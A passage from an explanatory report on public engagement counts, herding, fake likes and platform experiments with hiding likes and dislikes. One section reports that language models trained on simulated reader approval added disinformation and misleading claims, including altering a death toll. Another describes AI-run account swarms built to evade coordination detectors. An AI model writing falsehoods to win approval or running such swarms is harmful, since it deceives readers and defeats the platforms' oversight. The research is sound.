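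Van de Rijt also split the downloads in the original Music Lab experiments into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, popularity matched quality more closely in the later half. Averaging his figures over the eight worlds in each experiment gives these rank correlations between downloads and quality:

| | Earlier half | Later half | Later half if people had followed quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
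| First experiment (random order) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Second experiment (most downloaded first) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

He suggests that the first participants had no guide to the 48 unknown songs, and many therefore missed the best ones. Later participants tried popular songs, which were increasingly the good ones. Correction was nearly complete when the order was random, but noticeably less complete when the site ranked songs by popularity.

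These correlations compare the order of songs and ignore the distances between them. Van de Rijt claims that the better song usually ends up ahead, but he does not dispute that visible counts exaggerate the differences between songs. The order is enough for someone who only wants to know the winner. A ranking model also learns from the size of the difference, so an exaggerated difference can outweigh other reasons to show one item instead of another.

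None of the earlier experiments ran long enough to show where the counts would settle, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They made seven choices between pairs of items, including wallpapers, pieces of music, environmental measures and film stars running for US president. Without counts, 31 to 41 per cent chose the less popular option, A, over the other, B. Another group saw counts that started with 100 to 138 invented votes for A and 7 to 9 for B, which gave A about 93 per cent of the starting votes.

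The first 100 people who saw the false counts split about evenly between A and B, which corresponds to an influence weight of roughly 0.3. The next 100 chose A somewhat less often, and after that people consistently preferred B. B overtook A in all seven cases, and the group's final choices were close to those of people who saw no counts.

This is strong evidence against lock-in when people see both options side by side and have to pick one. Even then, correction can be slow. A typical option A started about 110 votes ahead, and at the rates van de Rijt reports, that lead would last roughly 600 choices.

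### When people never see the alternative

People in that experiment saw both options, but a feed leaves out most posts. Van de Rijt included another group to test what happens when popularity limits what people see.

In this group, the software picked two earlier participants, real or invented, at random and offered the next person only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen A, the software recorded another choice of A without asking. If one had chosen A and the other B, the person saw both options with their counts and chose between them.

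Let x be A's share so far, and let p be the probability that someone who sees both options chooses A. Two earlier choosers of A turn up with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x), so

P(next choice is A) = x² + 2x(1 − x)p

Subtracting x gives the direction in which the share moves:

P(next choice is A) − x = x(1 − x)(2p − 1)

This is zero or more whenever p is at least one half. With counts alone, an option with 93 per cent of the votes needs 93 per cent of the next choices to keep its share. When exposure follows popularity, it needs only half of the people who see both options to choose it.

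Even when p is below one half, correction can be extremely slow. Suppose A has 93 per cent of the votes, and 45 per cent of people who see both options choose A. Hardly anyone sees both options, so the expected movement back towards B is more than 70 times weaker than if everyone did.

A's lead locked in on two of the seven questions, those about presidential candidates and environmental measures. On these, A received 54 and 55 per cent of choices, although only 40 and 31 per cent of people chose it when they saw no counts. When van de Rijt displayed the false counts but let everyone see both options, B won on both questions. A needed both the false count and the restricted exposure to stay ahead. The count raised A's appeal above one half, and the restricted exposure kept most people from considering B.

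The rule in this experiment was harsher than that of most feeds, which show many posts at once and may reserve a place for one that few people have seen. Van de Rijt notes that milder advantages, such as a higher place on a complete list, did not prevent correction in Music Lab. A feed lies somewhere between the harsh rule and a complete list. In the simulated network of Morini and colleagues, ranking all posts by engagement kept 98 per cent of them out of every feed, which is closer to the harsh rule.

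Fake likes can also affect exposure directly if a platform uses early likes to decide which new posts to try out on strangers, as X reportedly does. Hiding the count would not prevent that.

Correction also takes time that many items don't get. In the 2014 experiment, petitions had practically stopped collecting signatures after two weeks. If the contest between the loaves ends after 1,000 choices, the wrong loaf has the higher visible count most of the time, even though A would have lost its lead at choice 6,760. Van de Rijt warns that people who manipulate counts may benefit from a temporary distortion. For instance, a false report of a bread recall can cause harm within an afternoon.

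So his argument works best for things people keep choosing for years, such as songs, books or recipes, if they can find the alternatives. Posts in a ranked feed often meet neither condition.

### How easy is it to buy fake engagement?

People were buying applause long before the internet. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* mentions claques, groups hired to applaud or heckle at theatres, and bidders who pushed up auction prices on the seller's behalf. Online, the main cost of faking engagement is getting accounts past a platform's checks. Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message, and there is now a market for these verifications.

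The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide, accounts on X and Instagram cost about $0.10 each, while WhatsApp accounts cost $1.02.

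One account can like many posts, so a like is far cheaper than an account. €10 could buy 10,000 likes or 200 comments, according to a 2022/2023 report by a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, quoted by the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index. A comment therefore cost fifty times as much as a like, so platforms have reason to treat comments as somewhat better evidence of real interest, at least until AI makes them as cheap as likes.

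The average price of a verification also rose in the month before national elections, by 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that buyers can use accounts from any country on those platforms, whereas the messaging apps reveal where a phone number comes from.

Platforms block some of this trade. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, only 21 per cent of attempts worked with one large provider, but more than 90 per cent worked with another. These rates don't measure how many of the accounts' likes a platform later removes, or how soon. The timing matters because deleting fake likes doesn't delete the real ones they have already attracted.

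### Accounts that don't look coordinated

Platforms and researchers generally find fake engagement by looking for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. A thousand accounts that like the same forty posts in the same order probably have the same owner. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that this method is becoming less effective. They describe networks of AI-run accounts that pursue a shared goal, keep consistent identities and memories, vary their tone and timing, and adjust to responses with little human oversight.

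Older botnets followed fixed scripts to repeat messages and inflate engagement. The new networks could join different communities, post what fits in, and like one another's posts to make a view seem widely held. They could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that get the most engagement. A visible count would then help the manipulators persuade users and see which version persuaded them.

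Schroeder and colleagues expect the damage to be greater where a platform's design amplifies signs of popularity. They also say that if AI-written posts flood the feeds, users and ranking models may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would leave ordinary people with a smaller audience.

Much of this is a forecast, and the authors present the harms as conditional. In their example from before generative AI, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Better technology may remove some of the limits on such campaigns, but nobody has yet measured how many extra real likes each fake like from an AI-run network attracts.

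Schroeder and colleagues see defence as a continuing arms race, in which platforms can make manipulation more expensive but can't prevent it entirely. They call for detectors that run constantly, with public audits, and for simulations that test those detectors against new tactics. They doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

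### What the law covers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has banned part of the trade in fake engagement. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) deals mainly with reviews, but one section prohibits selling or buying what it calls fake indicators of social media influence. *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators* (2024), a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists followers, views, likes, shares, reposts and comments among them.

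According to another law firm, ZwillGen, the ban on selling applies if the seller "knew or should have known" that the indicators were fake and if buyers could use them to materially misrepresent their influence or importance for a commercial purpose. WilmerHale's *FTC Finalizes Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) reports that the rule took effect on 21 October 2024, with civil penalties at the time of up to $51,744 for each knowing violation.

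The commercial purpose is an important limit because it may leave out campaigns that sell nothing and are meant only to change political opinions. The wording also fits visible counts better than hidden ones. An influencer who shows an advertiser 50,000 bought followers is clearly misrepresenting their influence. If only a ranking model registers the fake likes, it is less obvious whose influence they misrepresent, and to whom.

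### Do public counts help outsiders to spot fakes?

One argument for visible counts is that they help outsiders spot fake engagement. A journalist may notice that a post by an account with fifty followers has 40,000 likes and no comments, or that its likes arrived in a single minute. There seems to be no study of how many fakes people catch this way, or whether they catch fewer when a platform hides its counts.

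A visible total is probably a weak tool for detecting coordinated engagement. A post can also gain likes suddenly for honest reasons, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that real grassroots campaigns often come in bursts. To detect coordination, researchers need to know which accounts liked which posts and when. A platform can share or withhold that data whether or not it displays the count publicly, and its own detectors have access to all of it in either case.

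Public like and share counts matter more when a platform gives outsiders no other data. Platforms have a financial interest in high engagement figures, so even a crude outside check may be worth having.

Visible counts also help people who buy fake engagement. Someone who pays for 10,000 likes can check the post to see whether they arrived, then show the total to an advertiser or a voter. Without a public count, sellers would find it harder to prove delivery, and anyone who wanted likes only for show would have little reason to buy them. Buyers who want to fool the ranking model would still have a reason, but they would have to judge the result by how many people the post reached.

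## Do visible counts change what people post?

A baker who would never buy a like can still game the ranking by writing posts that people find hard to resist, even if few are glad to have seen them. This kind of gaming changes which posts there are to rank, because authors shift toward the kinds of posts that get engagement.

Some of the change in what people post would happen even on a platform that displayed no counts. We need a rough idea of how much before we can judge what displaying them adds.

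### What ranking by engagement selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what Twitter's ranking added beyond users' own choices of whom to follow. In February 2023, they asked 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

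The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

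Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. But participants wanted the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted its political tweets less.

As an alternative, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less hostile than Twitter's selection, but hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy.

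The 2026 study of X by Ziv Epstein and co-authors found a similar gap using people's general values. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts in their feeds on the same values. According to 404 Media, posts from accounts people followed reflected their values, but X's algorithm tended to amplify posts that didn't.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to people engaging more with content they disagree with, although the study found that pattern mainly in replies. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but Epstein doesn't know whether that is because X has more right-wing posts or because Democrats argue more with posts they dislike.

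Both studies took place on a site that displayed its counts, so neither can show that the gap would exist without them. Testing that requires a setting without counts.

### Why good posts contain bait

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who compete for a place in a feed where nobody sees engagement counts. Creators can invest in quality, which users value, or in bait, which attracts engagement but annoys users.

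Suppose two bakers each make a video, with quality q and bait b. Quality costs a baker q, and bait is free. Using one of the paper's examples with invented numbers, let the benefit to a viewer be

benefit = 0.5 + q − b

Viewers won't watch a video if this is below zero. Of the videos they would watch, the platform shows the one with the higher engagement, q + b. Having their video shown is worth 1 to a baker.

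Since bait takes no effort to add, each baker adds it until viewers are only just willing to watch, at b = 0.5 + q. Engagement is then 0.5 + 2q, so the better video wins. It also contains more bait, because viewers will put up with more of it in a better video.

In equilibrium, each baker picks q at random between 0 and 1. A baker who picks 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of winning and pays 0.7, so no choice is better than any other. The table gives the averages for the video that the platform shows:

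| Platform ranks by | Cost of bait | Quality | Bait | Benefit to viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Free | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Engagement | Half the cost of quality | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Quality | Either | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Nothing (random choice) | Either | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With random choice, neither baker makes any effort, yet viewers do better than under engagement ranking. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model if all users tolerate bait equally and even an effortless post is worth something to them. When users differ in their tolerance, either method can be better for them. Ranking by quality does best here, but a real platform can't observe quality directly.

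In the second row, quality surprisingly falls when bait takes more effort to make. The bakers still need bait to win, and the effort they put into it no longer goes into the video. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators then waste less effort working out how to game them. That conflicts with the Knight First Amendment Institute's worry about publishing weights. In the example, though, viewers gain nothing from the better videos, because the extra bait cancels out the extra quality.

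Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the predicted link between bait and quality in the survey data from the Twitter audit. Tweets that readers considered angrier had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the newest-first feed. This is weak support for the model because the correlations are small and the test uses likes to measure quality, when it is in doubt whether likes reflect quality. The same pattern would appear if anger simply attracted likes.

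### Language models that write for approval

An experiment with AI authors comes closer to a direct test. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, turn news articles into social media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers with different biographies, who compared two posts about the same article and picked one. El and Zou then trained each author model on the posts that most readers picked. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

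The simulated readers saw only the text of the posts, not like counts, when choosing between them. In every comparison, they chose the trained model's posts more often than the untrained model's. Posts from Qwen trained on comments won 57.5 per cent of the time.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the posts for disinformation. They also repeated the experiment with readers described only by demographic details such as age and income. The table shows how much the rate of disinformation changed:

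| Author model | Readers described by | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biography | +139% | +189% |
| Llama | Biography | −15% | −29% |
| Qwen | Demographics | −12% | +77% |
| Llama | Demographics | −25% | −3% |

The largest increase in false content was in Qwen's posts, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 to about 49 of the 1,024 test articles. But the rate fell in five of the eight cases, even though readers liked the posts more. Training on approval can therefore produce false content without visible counts, but it doesn't do so reliably.

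Other changes were more consistent. When El and Zou had the models write campaign statements for simulated voters, populist language increased in all eight cases. Misleading claims in sales pitches also increased in all eight, though some of those increases could have been due to chance.

The disinformation figures are uncertain. People checked only 20 of GPT-4o's labels for the social media posts and agreed with 18, and the rates are low enough that labelling errors could noticeably affect them. El and Zou showed real people the sales pitches but not the social media posts. They note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up details, which might reduce the problem.

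A ranking model does something similar to the training procedure, which kept the post that most readers preferred and discarded the other. If authors imitate the posts that do well, the next batch will contain more posts like them. But a ranking model doesn't write posts, so it can't change a death toll from 78 to 80, as one of the trained models did. The percentages don't carry over either, because feed users aren't forced to choose between two versions of the same story.

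### What authors learn from their own likes

Displaying counts can add to this kind of gaming in two ways. Authors see how many likes their own posts received, which rewards them for writing those posts. They also see the counts on other people's posts, which suggest what to imitate. A platform can keep the first effect without the second by showing authors their totals privately, as some did when they tested hidden likes.

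In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people to study how the likes people received affected what they posted later. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When someone's outraged tweets received twice the usual feedback one day, that person expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for the person's usual level of outrage, among other things.

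This effect is small. If each further doubling of feedback had the same effect, 32 times the usual feedback would increase the next day's outrage by 10 to 16 per cent. The effect was weaker for people with a longer history of tweeting and receiving feedback, who may already have learned what gets a response.

Feedback above a person's average for the past week predicted more outrage, while below-average feedback had no consistent effect. A person might therefore learn more from one outraged tweet that a ranking model happens to show to a huge audience than from several that get little feedback.

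People may also have tweeted more outrage for reasons unrelated to likes, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 participants each. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose to post either an outraged or a neutral political tweet, then saw how many likes it got. They had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants chose them more and more often. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those. People seem to learn from likes to post whatever their audience rewards, so likes lead to outrage only if the audience rewards it.

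It also matters which reactions the author can see. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023), in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, model an author who can take any of five positions on an issue, from one extreme to the other. The author has 50 contacts spread evenly over the positions, who tend to like posts close to their own view and dislike distant ones. Their formulas give these average reactions:

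| Post | Likes, if contacts can only like | Likes, if they can also dislike | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 18.1 | 12.3 | 21.7 |
| Extreme | 14.1 | 10.7 | 28.0 |

Without dislikes, the moderate post leads by 4 likes. With dislikes, it leads by about 8 in likes minus dislikes, so the author has a stronger incentive to be moderate.

Konovalova and colleagues tested this with 600 people who chose repeatedly between five options and earned points generated by the model. People chose the extreme options 27 per cent of the time when they received only positive points and 13 per cent of the time when they also received negative ones. However, participants were choosing between abstract options, not expressing opinions. In further simulations, the effect reversed when authors with extreme views enjoyed being disliked by the other side.

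Even with likes alone, authors in the model became less extreme over time, because moderate posts were close to more people's views. The opposite happened on Twitter when outraged tweets earned the most likes. Whether seeing their own counts leads authors to write better or worse posts depends on the audience, which a ranking model helps choose.

Authors can learn all of this without a public count. In the choice experiments, people learned from feedback on their own screens. Ranking can also directly increase the feedback an author receives. Konovalova and colleagues mention a LinkedIn experiment that gave some users' posts more prominence in their friends' feeds. Those users received more positive feedback, and more of them remained active.

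### Would a Trust button reward better posts?

If people learn from the rewards their posts receive, a platform could change what they post by changing the reward. Globig, Holtz and Sharot proposed in 2023 that platforms add a Trust button, which users would press for posts they find reliable.

In imitation Facebook feeds, users were about three times as likely to give Trusts to accurate posts as to inaccurate ones, even when the accurate posts went against their politics. People who received Trusts for what they shared went on to share more accurate posts, including dull ones, and fewer false but interesting ones. The improvement was larger after 80 posts than after 16.

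In that test of learning, participants received Trusts for sharing accurate information, so the experiment's design tied the reward to accuracy. On a platform, authors could weaken that link by trying to look trustworthy. For example, a false health claim introduced with "doctors confirm" might earn many Trusts. If the button became popular, people could also buy Trusts from fake accounts, just as they buy likes.

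The Trust button could still help train a ranking model even if the platform showed each post's total only to its author, because Trusts would reflect the post's accuracy better than likes do.

Habits may limit how quickly a new reward changes what people share. People whom experimenters rewarded for sharing misinformation continued to share more of it than others did after the rewards stopped. If the same is true of authors on real platforms, hiding or replacing a count might take a while to have its full effect.

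### What rivals learn from public counts

The experiments by Brady and colleagues also hint at how the counts on other people's posts affect what a person posts. Before choosing what to post, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. One group saw nine outraged tweets and three neutral ones, and the outraged tweets had more likes and shares. The other group saw only neutral tweets.

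In the first experiment, about 83 per cent of the group with the outraged feed began by posting an outraged tweet, compared with about 37 per cent of the other group. They made that choice before receiving any likes of their own. The second experiment gave similar results. Seeing a dozen tweets by other people strongly affected what participants posted, although the instructions had told them to work out what the network liked.

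The two feeds differed in both the amount of outrage and the displayed counts. Participants may have copied the outrage because it was common, because it was popular, or both. A third group that saw the feed with more outrage but without counts would have helped separate these explanations.

On Twitter, people in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their ideology, and responded less to likes on their own tweets. Brady and colleagues suggest that these people learn what is acceptable from the tweets around them. If so, hiding the likes on people's own tweets would have the least effect in the networks with the most outrage. But people who express a lot of outrage may also choose to follow extreme accounts, which would produce part of the pattern.

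Public counts also make it easier to find out which tricks work. A baker can sort a rival's videos by likes and copy the captions of the most popular ones. We can represent this in the clickbait model by reducing the effort that bait takes. Suppose hiding the counts raised that effort from nothing to half of what quality takes. Bait would fall by about a third, from 1.17 to 0.77, but quality would fall by more than half, and the viewer's benefit would rise only from 0 to 0.01.

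Immorlica and colleagues apply their argument to the ranking formula, not to public counts, and the costs in this example are invented. Still, the example shows that a platform could have less bait after hiding counts without becoming any better for its users.

AI authors could use public counts on a larger scale. El and Zou had to simulate an audience, but visible like counts on millions of posts show how real audiences reacted. Anyone who can collect those posts can train a model to write more like the popular ones. If public counts were hidden, they would have to rely on the results of their own posts or on simulated readers.

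### How much would remain without public counts?

If public counts were hidden, people would probably still do most of the gaming that consists of writing posts to attract likes and replies. A ranking model would still learn from likes and replies and favour posts that provoke them. Authors who saw their own totals privately would still know which posts had done well. Even without those totals, they could look at the posts near the top of their feeds and guess what the ranking favoured.

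Hiding public counts would remove an easy way to compare posts by different authors, and any satisfaction authors get from others seeing their success. Either could affect what people post. An author who wants to be seen as popular may put less effort into bait if only the ranking model receives the counts, but nobody seems to have measured how much less.

In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues compared two selections of existing tweets, so their results don't show whether visible counts change what people post. They note that engagement ranking may also have changed what people wrote, including the tweets in the newest-first feed. If so, their comparison understates the ranking's effect on anger and hostility.

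A direct test would distinguish between what authors learn from their own counts and what they learn from other people's. A platform could randomly decide which authors see their own totals and, independently, which authors see the totals on other people's posts. It would then need to judge the accuracy and value of each group's posts using a measure other than engagement. Readers would have to see the same display for every group, because otherwise the posts could receive different numbers of likes even if authors hadn't changed what they post.

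## What happened when platforms hid likes and dislikes?

News reports tend to describe several different changes as "hiding likes", but not all of them remove the number that later users might follow.

| What the platform hides | Example | Does the author still see it? | Does the ranking still use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of likes | Instagram, as an option since 2021 | Yes, unless they choose not to | Presumably |
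| Who liked a post | X since June 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| The number of dislikes | YouTube since November 2021 | Yes | Yes, according to YouTube |
| A new comment's score, for a limited time | Some communities on Reddit | Usually | Yes |

None of these changes shows what happens when a platform stops ranking by engagement. Most of the evidence is about how people felt or how active they were. The YouTube studies come closest to measuring manipulation, but none of the studies tested whether likes became a better guide to accuracy.

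### Instagram's hidden like counts

Instagram announced in July 2019 that it would test hiding likes on some posts. Good Morning America reported that the company wanted people to focus on the photos and videos instead of the numbers. *Are you 'frenvious' on Instagram?* (Abril, 2021) describes the aim as reducing the bad feelings that come from comparing yourself with others. In April 2021, the company instead began testing a choice for users to hide the likes on their own posts, hide them on everyone else's, or leave things as they were.

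A month later, everyone on Instagram and Facebook got that choice. Facebook (2021) explained that hidden counts had helped some people and annoyed others, who used likes to see what was popular. Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* reports that, after two years of tests, hiding likes didn't seem to meaningfully reduce the pressure on young people or anyone else.

The option had no large effect on how much people used the app either, according to Bloomberg's *Instagram will let users hide likes. Follower counts are staying*. Some people used it more because they felt less pressure to perform, while others used it less because they found it harder to see what was trending.

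We can't learn much about likes as training data from stable activity, because likes can move from one post to another without changing the total. Suppose a good loaf and a dull one get 60 likes each when counts are visible, and 80 and 40 when they are hidden. The total is the same, but the likes are now a better guide to quality. Hiding counts could also make likes less informative. On Yourfeed, showing counts had no significant effect on how much news people shared, but it more than doubled the gap in sharing between true and false items.

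Making the feature optional also limited its effect on the signal. In the feedback model, a viewer who hides counts has an influence weight of 0. If one viewer in ten hid them and the rest had a weight of 0.5, the average weight would be 0.45, and 1,000 viewers would be equivalent to about 188 independent ones instead of 134. Even this small gain depends on people who hide counts having the same tastes as everyone else. If they don't, comparing their likes with other people's won't isolate the effect of the count.

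Meta has since moved towards displaying more numbers. In July 2026 it was testing view counts on Facebook posts, and Instagram and Threads already had them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook tests view count display for posts*). Users who saw both view and like counts could roughly work out what share of viewers liked a post.

### X hid the names and kept the totals

On 12 June 2024, X stopped letting users see who had liked other people's posts. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *When "Likers" Go Private*, studied whether people then became more willing to like posts that might embarrass them. They collected 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They considered it risky to be seen liking posts by politicians, political influencers, OnlyFans performers and people the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as extremists. They compared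 these accounts with those of actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which estimates from a comparison group what would have happened without the change. If they had only compared likes before and after, they could have mistaken the effect of an election campaign for the effect of privacy. In an invented example, likes per post rise 10 per cent for politicians, from 1,000 to 1,100, and 8 per cent for singers, the comparison group, from 2,000 to 2,160. The estimated effect is then 1.10/1.08 − 1, or about 1.9 per cent. The estimate is valid only if likes for both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the new policy.

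The estimate was a rise of 1.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.3 to +4.3. Chuai and colleagues also compared likes with reposts on the risky accounts, because the policy did not affect reposts. Likes fell by 1.0 per cent relative to reposts, but this change was not significant either.

They then asked 203 American users of X how likely they would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to like posts on various topics if their likes were public or private. For posts about abortion, the average was 35.5 with public likes and 40.3 with private ones. Averages for other controversial topics also rose by 3 to 5 points. Chuai and colleagues argue that these changes within individuals did not significantly change the group average, because the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap. But the same people answered both questions, so the average of their individual changes is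 the change in the average. The survey therefore shows a small rise in stated willingness to like these posts.

A small rise in actual likes would be hard to detect. Nearly half of the participants first heard about private likes from the survey, and earlier research cited by Chuai and colleagues suggests that people act on only about half of their intentions. Together, these could turn a rise of about 9 to 13 per cent in willingness into a rise of 2 or 3 per cent in likes. The comparison between groups of accounts can't rule out an effect that small. The comparison with reposts appears to rule it out, but the gap between likes and reposts had varied by more than 4 per cent in the weeks before the change.

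The study provides little evidence about hiding counts, because X continued to display the totals, so neither the presence nor the strength of that cue changed. The design also cancels out anything that affects all posts equally, so the estimate could still have been zero if people had followed the crowd less on every kind of post once the names were hidden.

The change may matter more for detecting fake engagement, because outsiders can no longer see which accounts liked a post. The total number of likes, which is more useful to people who buy likes, is still public.

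### YouTube's hidden dislikes

In March 2021, YouTube began testing designs without a public dislike count, partly because watching the number rise might encourage people to join a campaign against a video, MyJoyOnline reported. Matt Koval, YouTube's creator liaison, compared the count to a visible scoreboard in a game, according to Social Media Today.

On 10 November 2021, YouTube announced that it was hiding the dislike count on all videos. Viewers could still use the button, and creators could still see their totals privately. In *An update to dislikes on YouTube*, YouTube reported that hiding the count had reduced "dislike attacks", in which people try to drive up a video's dislikes, but did not say by how much. It also reported that these attacks were proportionately more common on smaller channels. According to a YouTube video quoted by the Prindle Institute (2021), YouTube's experiment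 with hiding the count covered millions of viewers and videos and found no noticeable difference in viewership.

Jung, Salminen and Jansen (2022), in *The Effect of Hiding Dislikes*, compared 478 videos that a large news organisation posted in September 2021 with 394 from that December. Dislikes fell from 9.2 to 7.4 per cent of all likes and dislikes. Jung and colleagues report that likes fell too, but the December videos were fewer and seem to have had fewer views. Dividing their published sums by the number of videos gives these averages:

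| | September | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes per 1,000 views | 17.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
| Dislikes per 1,000 views | 2.3 | 1.9 | −19% |

Nearly all the comparisons they repeated on five other channels showed significant shifts. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the news could explain some of the difference. Jung and colleagues warn against comparing votes from before and after the change, a warning that also matters for a ranking model trained on both.

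### Did the remaining dislikes fit the videos better?

The strongest evidence comes from Freimane (2024), *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity*. Researchers could still download dislike counts for 34 days after YouTube hid them. Freimane used this period to compare dislikes on trending videos in Canada and the United States, and used software to identify creators as men or women from their profile photos.

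After the change, dislikes per 1,000 views fell from 1.4 to 0.9 on women's videos and rose from 1.1 to 1.2 on men's, although the increase was not significant.

Men and women made different kinds of videos, so Freimane trained a model on men's videos to predict how many dislikes a woman's video would have received if a man had made it. The model used features such as category, views, likes and comments. After controlling for this prediction, dislikes on women's videos fell by about 24 per cent relative to men's. The fall was larger among the most disliked videos. Before the change, women at the 90th percentile of dislikes received 35 per cent more than men at that percentile, but women at the 10th percentile received slightly fewer than men.

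This suggests that some dislikes had reflected who made the video rather than what was in it. In E = V + D, hiding the count reduced part of D. A model trained on the earlier dislikes could have ranked women's videos too low. The later votes would then be a better training signal, even though there were fewer of them.

Freimane attributes the fall to fewer dislike attacks, which fits the pattern, but the data don't show who voted or whether they coordinated. Ordinary viewers influenced by a high count would also have added the most extra dislikes to the most disliked videos. Either explanation implies that showing the count led to dislikes that the video's content alone would not have drawn.

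The result may not apply to most of YouTube. Freimane's sample contains only trending videos, mainly from large channels, whereas YouTube says that attacks were more common on small channels. The sample from after the change is also too small to show that the gap between men and women disappeared, because a gap of the original size, about 14 per cent on average, is within the margin of error.

Hiding the count probably removed some useful dislikes as well. Freimane lists four reasons to press the dislike button: to improve one's own recommendations, to inform the creator, to warn other viewers and to join an attack. The last two make little sense when nobody can see the total. If a baking video recommends a dangerous way to sterilise jars, a viewer who would have disliked it to warn others may no longer bother. The remaining dislikes might reflect viewers' own tastes more and a video's safety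 or accuracy less.

### Comments and new videos

Freimane found little sign that people turned to angry comments when their dislikes were no longer visible, and the most negative comments became slightly less negative. But Zhang and Ng (2024), in *Beyond dislike counts*, found that hiding dislikes increased negative expression and reduced commenting. They combined an experiment on an imitation YouTube page with an analysis of real reactions over time. People's political views influenced their responses more than the visible counts did.

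The two findings may be compatible. Freimane compared changes on women's videos with changes on men's, so an increase in negativity on both would largely cancel out. If angry viewers do move to the comments, they could end up promoting the videos they dislike, just as angry replies can promote posts on X.

The change also seems to have led women to post more videos. Relative to men, they posted 8.4 per cent more afterwards, and their channels' monthly views rose by 15.5 per cent, although the second figure is very uncertain. Creators could still see their own dislikes, so the most likely explanation is that women received fewer of them. In Korea and Japan, where Freimane found no gender gap in dislikes before the change, it had no detectable effect on the number of videos or views.

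### YouTube Shorts loses the dislike button

In summer 2026, YouTube went further on Shorts, its short videos, and removed the dislike button itself. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube updates reaction options for Shorts*, reports that YouTube replaced the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a heart and more detailed feedback options. Viewers can now choose "Not Interested" to improve their recommendations.

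Hiding the dislike count changes how people use the button, but removing the button means the ranking model gets no new dislikes. "Not Interested" may still be a better label for personal recommendations, because it reflects the viewer's own interest and has no public total to inflate. It could be a worse guide to quality, since people can be uninterested in an excellent video.

Longer videos still have a dislike button. In October 2026, Oberoi (2026) reported in *YouTube's war on the Dislike button appears to be far from over* that YouTube was testing a design that moved the button into a menu. Stinson (2026) reported in *Can't Find YouTube's Dislike Button?* that Google said the change affected only creators looking at their own videos. YouTube had not restored the public dislike count by then, though some browser extensions display their own tallies.

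### Showing the count later

A platform can also hide a count only during the period when early luck or planted votes can distort it most. Reddit lets a community's moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time. Hacker News, a technology forum, permanently hides each comment's score from everyone except its author. Both sites still use votes to order comments.

The feedback model gives an idea of what a delay could achieve. Suppose a platform hides the count from the first 100 of a post's 1,000 viewers and then displays it, including those first votes. The table shows how many independent viewers the final count is worth:

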